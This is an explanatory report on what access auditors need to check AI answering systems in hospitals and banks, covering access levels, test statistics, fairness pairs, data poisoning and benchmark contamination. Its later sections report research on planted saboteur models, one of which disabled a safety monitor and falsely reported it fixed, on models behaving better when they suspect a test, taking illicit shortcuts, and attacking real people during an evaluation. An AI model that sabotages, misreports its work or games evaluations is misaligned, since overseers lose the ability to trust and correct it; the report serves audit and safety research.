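# What access is needed to audit AI question-answering systems used in high-stakes decisions

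## What is an audit of an AI answering system, and what can an auditor see?

An AI answering system is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer written by a language model, a program that composes text by predicting one word after another. Hospitals and banks are trying out such systems on questions where a wrong answer can injure a patient or keep an applicant from getting a loan. An audit is a structured check of stated claims about the system against evidence, by someone who reports the result. It is a third-party audit if the auditor neither built nor deploys the system. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) use "third-party" only for auditors whom the audited company has not hired. They compare AI audits to those of American car makers, which publish fuel economy figures that the Environmental Protection Agency then audits.

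An audit goes further than a test, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). A test yields observations of how a system behaved under particular conditions, while an auditor must judge whether the evidence is sufficient to support a claim, and where it stops being sufficient. The claim therefore has to specify what is being audited, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions, and an acceptance criterion. For example, "Our dosing assistant is safe" is too vague to audit, but an auditor could assess the claim that "on ward nurses' questions about adult paracetamol, the assistant approves fewer than one in a thousand doses above the limit in the hospital's drug guide."

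Two invented systems serve as running examples. A hospital's system answers nurses' questions about doses, and a bank's system answers questions about whether an applicant qualifies for a loan.

### One question on its way through the system

A nurse asks an AI system, "My patient took 1,000 mg of paracetamol at 8 a.m. It is now noon. Can she have another 1,000 mg?" Suppose the hospital's drug guide follows the US label for Extra Strength Tylenol, which allows 1,000 mg every six hours and 3,000 mg in a day. The right answer is no, not before 2 p.m.

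The hospital's software first places the question below a set of standing instructions that the nurse never sees. Even short instructions can greatly affect the answer. *Janus* (2026), a paper on verifiable records for AI agents, prints the instructions for a model acting as a loan underwriter. One sentence limits the bank's lending to personal loans of up to 5,000 euros for a stated, legitimate purpose, and it is also the only place the model is told that amounts are in cents. The researchers left this sentence out in one arm of their experiment.

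The next step is document search, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection of documents and copies the passages that best match the question into the model's input. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) describes such a system for questions about which drugs are unsafe for pregnant women, children and people on several medicines.

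The model receives the instructions, passages and question as one long text. It then produces an answer, sometimes after writing a reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards that answer. Filters, which may be small models themselves, screen the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user, and can block either. Finally, the software writes a log. A good log records the question, the passages and the model version, not just the answer.

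If the system wrongly tells the nurse yes, the model may have made an arithmetic error. Or the search may have retrieved the entry for Regular Strength Tylenol, which has a smaller dose (650 mg) that patients may repeat after four hours, and the model may have correctly applied the interval from that wrong entry. An auditor who sees only the answer cannot tell which failure occurred. Similarly, an auditor who can only ask questions cannot study the filters separately from the model behind them.

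The parts surrounding a model can change its error rate even when its weights stay the same. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight models, changing only what accompanied the question. With a reminder to check strength, timing and missing information, one model, GPT-5.4-mini, went from approving 22.8% of the forbidden doses to approving none, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9% because it now declined to decide on questions that had a clear answer. With a sheet of drug facts instead, all eight models became more accurate, but six became worse at noticing that a question lacked the information needed to answer it. An error rate that an auditor measures on the bare model, through its developer's interface, therefore does not carry over to the hospital system that the nurse uses.

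*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a system similar to the bank's, a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that helps human reviewers check corporate loan applications against Erste's lending policy. A model first turns the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 rules. It then checks one application against one rule at a time and returns a verdict (compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information, or manual review) with a written justification, and the software stores both. Of 396 such checks on 11 real applications, 25 ended in "missing information", mostly because the rule referred to a document that the checker could not open, a problem that a better model would have done little to fix.

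Erste Bank uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the cloud company Databricks hosts. The bank holds the instructions, the rules and the stored verdicts, and Anthropic holds the weights and the training data. An auditor who wants to see everything therefore needs access from more than one organization, a point that *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes about deployers in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

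### Where the weights come from

A language model is a fixed arrangement of calculations with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The software then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, adjusts all the weights accordingly by a small amount, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Then they freeze the weights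 and put the model to use.

Nobody writes a rule about paracetamol into the model. Any ability it has to answer dosing questions is spread across unlabelled weights, so an auditor can have the weights without understanding them.

Models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the outcome also depends on the model's design, the training settings and the random starting values. An auditor therefore can't tell from the training data alone what a model will do. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs at least to put questions to the finished model, since its behavior can't be observed any other way. The auditor can learn from the data and training code what could have gone wrong and what the developers chose to do about it.

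### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful vocabulary for what an auditor can see, and also argues that auditors should have more access. Three of its terms need defining. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular question. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. An attack is an input designed to make the system fail.

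| Access | What the auditor sees | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (output testing) | Answers to questions of the auditor's choice | Sets of test questions; hand-written attacks; automated attacks that need only the answers; attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internals, for example the probabilities the model gives to words | All black-box tests, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
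| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | All grey-box tests, plus gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations, study of internal mechanisms, and retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Review of data, methods and code; new tests aimed at what the developer's tests missed |

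Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; in that comparison, an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three levels. An auditor who holds only the bank's files can read the lending instructions but cannot submit an application. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any white-box test through an interface on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

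In the bank's case, output testing means submitting made-up applications and reading the decisions. With grey-box access, the auditor might learn that a refusal was narrow because the model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.52 and "approve" 0.48. White-box access would let the auditor look for where in the model the applicant's name influences the result. The instructions, policy documents and logs fall under outside-the-box access because they are deployment details, but the bank could provide them without the model developer's help.

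Other papers define these terms differently, so anyone comparing audit reports should check which definitions each report uses. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classes access to the logs, instructions and document store, but not the weights, as grey-box. Casper and colleagues would class all of that as outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box and de facto white-box access.

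Reasoning traces are hard to place in these access categories. None of the four 2024 definitions mentions them. Charnock and colleagues list the raw trace under black-box access, which makes sense because the trace is text the model outputs, and reading it requires no view of the internals. But users may get only a summary of the trace, or nothing, so two auditors who both report black-box access may have seen very different amounts. A log may also lack the trace. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models in one condition to reason step by step before deciding, but stored only the decision and the score. The justification given with a loan verdict differs from a trace because it is part of the answer, and the model may have written it after settling on the verdict. Under any access label, auditors need evidence to judge how far either text reflects what actually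 produced the answer (its faithfulness).

### Five claims an audit may test

The access an auditor needs may depend on the claim being tested. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines this possibility by varying model access, data and computing power together. Five claims matter for the hospital and the bank.

Before the hospital can state an error rate, it must decide what counts as an error. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found that a system reviewing British patients' medicines flagged every case with a problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of the cases without one. Yet its output was fully correct in under half of all cases, because it often detected that something was wrong but misjudged what the problem was or what to do about it. The kind of error matters too. In the dosing experiment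 by Kousar and colleagues, two models with nearly equal accuracy (53.0% and 54.3%) wrongly approved 14.0% and 48.2% of forbidden doses, respectively.

The claim a bank can least avoid making is that it treats groups equally. Morla and colleagues test one version of this claim by changing only the applicant's name on a loan application, using six variants that suggest different combinations of race and gender. They record both the approval decision and the interest tier, because an approved applicant can still be charged more. Another version of the claim is that groups in the real pool of applicants are approved at equal rates. A bank can pass the name test and fail this one if the groups differ in income. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls what happens when nobody settles beforehand which version of equal treatment applies. The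 news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Its developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

A hospital might also claim that its system has no hidden flaw, meaning one that ordinary questions do not reveal. This is a claim about every question anyone could ask. For example, someone could have put false material in the training data (data poisoning) so that the model approves any dose whenever a certain brand name appears. The error rate would barely change, because it reflects the questions nurses usually ask.

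An auditor may also need to find the cause of a particular answer. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know what produced that refusal, which the bank's average performance can't explain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an imagined case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions hidden in the text the model receives, a model update, or weak controls on the assistant's power to make transactions. The firm can search its logs and documents, and the model's developer can examine the fine-tuning data. A regulator who sees only the harmful answers has to infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

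Finally, checking compliance with a rule depends on whether the rule governs the system's answers, people's actions, or both. New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, which Cen and Alur use as their case study, governs both. An independent auditor must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must have had this done within the past year, publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Test questions can't show whether an employer sent the notices. The city's rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it. A bank under a similar rule would have to work out whether its auditor should examine the system's verdict or the loan officer's decision after reading it.

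## What can testing the answers establish?

A system's answers are the most direct evidence about its error rate. If a nurse acts on a wrong answer and gives a patient too much paracetamol, the harm is the same whether the fault lay in the model's weights, the document search or a filter. Testing the answers catches faults in any of these parts, provided the auditor questions the hospital's whole system and not the model alone. Anyone who can use a system can also test it this way, so a patients' group could check a public health chatbot without the developer's help.

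### Why reading the code is a poor substitute

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code, the instructions that programmers write, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision is fair. Their best example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, but it passed an open review and nobody noticed it for two years. Even commercial tools built to find that class of error missed it. Much of a system's behaviour also can't be determined from its code alone, because the same line can do different things depending on the version of another program it relies on.

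The problem is worse with machine learning because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the code contains only the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. An auditor reading the code couldn't tell whether the bank was running it with weights that treat applicants alike or with weights that don't.

Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim in a footnote and call it unsubstantiated. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, asked the EU to delete the parts of its AI Act that let authorities see source code in specific situations. Its reasons have little to do with whether code is informative. *Digital simplification package* (2025) argues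 that authorities can't keep code safe, that leaks would help competitors, and that forced disclosure conflicts with the EU's trade agreement with Japan.

DIGITALEUROPE defines source code narrowly, leaving out documentation, training data, weights and logs, so an argument that code reveals little does not justify withholding those from an auditor. Kroll and colleagues do not support Google's "always" either. They note that an auditor who sees the internals can choose better tests. Suppose the bank's software refuses every application above a set amount before the model reads it. An auditor who has found that rule in the code can test one such application and infer the result for the rest. An outsider could only guess at the rule after seeing many refusals.

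### How much a clean run proves

The hospital claims that its assistant approves fewer than one in a thousand doses above the limit. Suppose an auditor tests this claim with *n* questions whose correct answer is no, and the assistant answers no every time. The auditor still needs to know how high the assistant's true error rate, *p*, could be.

If each answer has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

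(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for use when *n* is above 30. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a lower one.

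For the dosing assistant, 3,000 answers with no wrongful approvals put the upper bound on the true rate of such approvals at 0.1%, just enough to support the hospital's claim. That bound still allows 1,000 wrongly approved doses per million questions about forbidden doses. Smaller tests support much weaker claims. In the dosing experiment by Kousar and colleagues, a reminder cut one model's wrongful approvals to zero, but the experiment had only 230 questions. Even if all of them had concerned forbidden doses, the true rate could have been as high as 1.3%.

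The bound depends on how many of the questions could reveal a wrongful approval. If only a tenth of nurses' questions are about doses that the drug guide forbids, 3,000 ordinary questions contain about 300 that could do so, and the bound is 1%.

A test that allows no errors will also fail many good systems. An assistant that wrongly approves one dose in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would answer 3,000 questions without an error only about 22% of the time. The auditor can allow for this by planning a larger test. With exactly one error the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, so roughly 4,750 questions with one error support the same claim as 3,000 with none. But the auditor has to settle the plan beforehand or use a statistical method designed for stopping early, because the 95% confidence level doesn't hold if questions are added until the result looks good.

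A system can also meet an overall bound on its error rate and still be dangerous for a particular group of patients. Suppose the assistant errs on one in twenty questions about patients with liver disease, and these make up 1% of all questions. Those errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. A test of 3,000 questions would include about 30 about such patients, and the system would have a 21% chance of answering all 30 correctly. To bound the error rate at 0.1% in each of 20 patient groups, the auditor needs 3,000 answers per group with no errors, or 60,000 in all.

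Each of the 20 bounds still has its own 5% chance of being wrong. If all 20 groups had error rates just above the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. Being 95% confident in all the bounds together takes about 6,000 clean answers per group, or 120,000 in total. These tests don't require access to the weights, but they do require many questions and someone to mark the answers.

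### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this a condition of any prediction from testing. It adds that a product's reliability depends on where it is used. The same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. If a system makes no errors on test questions from adult wards, that is therefore only weak evidence of how reliable it would be in a children's hospital.

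The obvious source of realistic questions for an audit is the hospital's log, which an outsider can't see. So an auditor who wants only to test answers may still need some outside-the-box access to do it well. The auditor would also have to trust the log. Kroll and colleagues warn that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite to show events that never happened, unless the operator restricts access to them or sends them to a separate machine.

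The questions must also be independent. If 300 questions are each asked in ten wordings, and the system tends to get all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, the 3,000 answers provide less evidence than 3,000 independent questions would. In the worst case, the bound is 1%, the same as for 300 questions.

The bound also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. If the marker spots only 80% of wrongful approvals, 3,000 answers marked clean support a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This difference is small, but the calculation assumes that the marker misses errors at random. A marker who works from an outdated drug guide will miss the same kind of error every time, and asking more questions will not reveal it.

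Finally, the whole system must stay the same, including the model version, instructions and documents. Even a repair counts as a change. Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might make the system. They think one can gain confidence in a fix only by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. If the auditor finds an error at question 2,900 and the hospital corrects the instructions, the auditor must start counting again from zero.

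### Paired questions and unequal treatment

Output testing can support one kind of causal conclusion, about whether a protected trait or something that signals it affects a decision. In a paired test, such as Morla and colleagues' name test, two loan applications differ only in that trait or signal. If the bank's system approves one and refuses the other, the difference can't be due to income or debts.

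A changed verdict could be due to chance, though, because language models often choose their words partly at random. An auditor should also submit some applications twice without changing them, to learn how often the verdict changes by chance. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose the verdict differs in 40 out of 1,000 pairs, and the applicant with the first name gets the better verdict in 30 of those. If the name made no difference, each applicant should get the better verdict in about half of those 40 pairs, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

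Auditors can also compare a model's answers across groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) measures demographic parity, the difference between groups in how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If the bank approves 60% of one group and 52% of another, the gap is 8 percentage points. An auditor who also knows the correct decision for each case can compare groups among applicants who deserved a loan, and separately among those who didn't. This measure, called equalized odds, helps auditors avoid mistaking a real difference in creditworthiness for bias.

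Pairs can detect much smaller effects than separate samples can with the same number of queries. The 1,000 pairs above show a 2-point advantage for the first name, give or take 1.2. Two separate samples of 1,000 applicants each, about half of them successful, would measure a gap only to within about 4 points. But pairs miss bias that works through something other than the name. If a system marks applicants down for living in a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group, it still passes the test, because both halves of each pair have the same postcode.

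The number of queries an auditor needs to compare groups depends partly on what the system returns. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) simulates an auditor who keeps querying until there is enough evidence for a verdict. For one model, tested on American census data, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries with access only to decisions, and 708 with access to logits, the raw scores behind the decisions. On an easier dataset, the same model took 191 queries with decisions and 77 with logits. The size of the reduction depends on how close the true gap is to the legal limit. An auditor without logits can often compensate by asking more questions. This fits the finding by Goyal and colleagues that data and computing power improve fairness estimates more than model access does.

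In medicine, the auditor has to choose carefully which trait to vary. The correct dose limit may depend on age, weight or pregnancy, so a different answer for a pregnant patient may be correct. A pair of questions that differ only in the patient's name or religion is a clearer test.

Neither method explains why a system treats two people differently. Kroll and colleagues note that the cause could be a special rule for one of the cases, two cases that naturally fall into different categories, or a decision rule that is very sensitive to small changes. They also warn that a structured audit reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly from those tested. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test pairs in advance can correct the output on those pairs without fixing the underlying bias. The auditor should keep the test pairs secret and write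 new ones for each audit.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants ran into the limits of output testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an expected wait of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

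Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a long spell without failures should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require observing a billion clean hours first. In the hospital example, 3,000 clean answers give even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean. At 500 such questions a day, those next 3,000 answers cover six days.

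A developer's record can only partly fill the gap left by testing. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good products out of five, the probability that the next one is good is 6/7, or about 86%. They judge that adding a good record to a clean test raises confidence, but not dramatically. An observer who wants to conclude that a program typically runs a million hours between failures, after testing it for only a thousand, must essentially have believed it before the test began.

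According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest safety level. But it also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

An answering system is easier to test than a flight controller in one important respect. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. With tests of a tenth of a second each, a system that gets ten inputs a second in service needs over a million years of testing, while one that gets a single input a month needs 16 days. A nurse asks a handful of questions in a shift, and an auditor can send thousands at once. The bottleneck moves to the marking, which Butler and Finelli also mention. At one minute per answer,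 the work grows as follows:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Time to mark them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

Marking the number of answers in the last row would take one pharmacist nearly thirty years. A program could mark them far faster, but the auditor would then have to show that the program almost never passes a bad answer. A hospital could therefore afford to test whether an assistant errs once in a hundred or a thousand answers. A claim that it errs only once in a million needs other support, such as a simple rule outside the model that blocks any dose above the maximum.

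### Searching for a saboteur

Random test questions are a poor way to find a hidden flaw. If the brand name that triggers a poisoned dosing model occurs in one question in 100,000, a test of 3,000 realistic questions has a 97% chance of missing it. An auditor can do better by writing questions meant to provoke misbehaviour, but the results then no longer estimate the system's error rate in normal use.

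Anthropic tried this approach on models with flaws it had planted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work. To make each saboteur, the researchers instructed a model to do damage, collected its responses, deleted the instructions and the reasoning, and trained a fresh copy on what remained. One saboteur was trained on openly destructive examples and the other two on subtler ones. One of those two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically.

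An automated auditor then held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

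Five correct labels are weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each model would get them all right once in 32 attempts. The transcripts are stronger evidence. In one, a user asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, leaving it unable to detect anything, and reported that the service was fixed.

The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked individual incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid those results. All five models, including the harmless ones, behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models, which made their averages hard to tell apart. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. According to Treutlein and colleagues, all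 three would have stood out on their scores alone if compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. An auditor of the dosing assistant should therefore read the worst answers as well as count them.

Some of the evidence came from reasoning traces, which an outside auditor might not get. In one conversation an employee pressed a model to release another model without permission. The model checked the rule he cited, found that it didn't exist, and correctly refused. It described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic only in its trace, where it also considered that refusing might earn it trust for later. Treutlein and colleagues think the audit would probably have succeeded without the traces, because Bowman also found openly destructive actions by all three saboteurs.

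The result supports only the claim that someone who knows the developer's work well can search a model's outputs and find sabotage that the model does not try to conceal. The researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide from an audit, and the sabotage had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. A model that deliberately did slightly worse work would be harder to catch, since each lapse could pass for an honest mistake. The auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with its actual ability, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated auditor do that effectively. They also warn that a model might notice the audit and behave well until it is over.

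## When do good test results mislead?

A dosing assistant can pass a large, carefully marked test and still harm patients. The test may miss a rare flaw, or the model may have been trained on the test questions. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, or the auditor may have tested a different system from the one nurses use. An auditor can guard against some of these failures by writing better questions, but can detect others only from records that the hospital or its suppliers hold.

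### Flaws that almost no question triggers

Take again the poisoned dosing model, which approves any dose when a question mentions a certain brand name. If one question in a million does so, the chance that 10,000 random questions include at least one such mention is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. A 95% chance takes about three million questions. Yet a national health line that answers a million questions a month would give the dangerous approval about once a month.

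Benchmark scores don't reliably reveal such flaws either, since medical models that researchers deliberately poisoned have matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. Casper and colleagues say the flaws are hard to find because there are so many possible inputs that an auditor who sees only answers has to guess which ones matter.

In a targeted search, the auditor lists every item of a certain kind that could trigger the flaw and tries each one, instead of sampling at random. If the drug dictionary holds 20,000 brand names, 20,000 questions will expose any single name that triggers the flaw every time. If the name triggers it only half the time, asking five questions per name gives a 97% chance of catching it, but this takes 100,000 questions.

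A more complicated trigger takes far more tests to find. If the trigger is two brand names together, there are about 200 million pairs to try, and if it is an arbitrary string of eight letters, there are about 209 billion strings. Someone who plants a flaw can deliberately choose such a trigger.

In *SolidGoldMagikarp* (2023), Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported a trigger that nobody had planted. Language models read text in chunks, called tokens, from a fixed list, which had 50,257 entries for OpenAI's GPT-3. One entry was a Reddit username, SolidGoldMagikarp. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat this name, it answered "distribute". Almost no random test question would contain the name. They found it by studying how two open-weight models that used the same list represented its entries, and then tried the odd ones on GPT-3. An auditor with only the list could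 also have found the fault by asking the model to repeat each entry.

A search that finds no failures supports only a narrow claim. After 20,000 clean answers, the auditor of the dosing assistant can say that no single brand name reliably triggers a wrongful approval in the wording tested. The assistant may still have hidden flaws, and the hospital needs to test it on random questions to estimate its ordinary error rate.

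### Questions the model has already seen

Many benchmarks are public, and copies of their questions and answers end up on web pages that developers use to train models. Training makes a model more likely to produce the words that followed a question in the copy, so it can give the right answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it particularly undermines claims about error rates.

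Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions on a 1,000-question pharmacology exam without having seen them. If 300 of the questions leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right, it scores 79%. A hospital that requires 75% would accept a model that falls short of its standard.

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real faults in public programs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models only the written description of each fault, without the program, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's tasks but only 53% on tasks from programs outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that the models had learned about the benchmark's programs in training. It doesn't prove that they had memorised the repairs, and a model that knows a popular program well is useful to people who work on it.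 But a bank can't count on the same performance on its own private code.

An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the test questions. Without that access, the auditor depends on what the developer reports. Some developers publish a contamination disclosure. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, explains that in such a disclosure the developer states that a model accidentally trained on its own test data and says whether this inflated its scores. Simula judged that Anthropic provided more information on this than OpenAI and Google did in the reports it compared.

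The best remedy is for the auditor to write new questions and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets, which requires no disclosure. In the pharmacology example, the score would fall from 79% to about 70%. The new set has to be large enough to distinguish such a drop from chance. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 points with 100 new questions, but only about 4 points with 1,000, so the larger set would show the drop clearly.

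The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones, or the auditor will mistake a drop in score caused by harder questions for evidence of a leak. The auditor can check this by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. That model can't have seen either set, so its two scores should be about the same if the sets are equally hard.

A short program can produce new dosing questions by varying the drug, strength, previous dose and time, and can work out the correct answers from the drug guide. Questions that call for clinical judgment take far more work, because pharmacists have to write them and agree on the answers, so they are worth protecting. Sending them to a model through its developer's interface gives the developer a copy. The auditor must therefore either get a commitment that the developer won't train on them or replace them for the next audit.

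### Models that recognise a test

New questions don't help if the model can identify them as an auditor's. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses its tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

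A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. The 96% figure also covers only one test, and doesn't show how often the model has the same thought while answering ordinary questions. If it also had the thought in 90% of ordinary conversations, the thought would barely distinguish tests from ordinary use.

How often the model suspects a test matters if suspicion changes its behavior. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 such tests and sees no misconduct. The model suspected a test in about 960 of them, so only 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. By the rule of three, 40 clean runs can only rule out misconduct rates above roughly 7%, but the auditor might have reported a bound of 0.3% using all 1,000 runs.

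Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

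This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The same post also reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the researcher's purpose-built traps, which made it look far more honest than other models. But it did cheat on a task from an established coding benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws. An auditor who relied on obvious traps would have overestimated its honesty.

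In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined each conversation with tools for reading the model's internals, and another model scored how much awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations scored high enough to indicate that this awareness had shaped something the model did, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

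A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make it behave worse. During an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. So an auditor should not excuse a failed test because the model suspected it was being tested, although the same suspicion makes a passed test weaker evidence of good behaviour.

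Test recognition is a smaller problem for ordinary questions. An alignment evaluation usually stages an unusual situation, such as an unguarded chance to break a rule, and the model may recognise the staging. If the auditor instead copies real questions from the hospital's log, such as a nurse's question about paracetamol, and asks each in a separate conversation, the model receives much the same text as it would from a nurse. Test recognition therefore casts more doubt on the claim that the assistant has no hidden flaw than on the measured error rate for routine questions.

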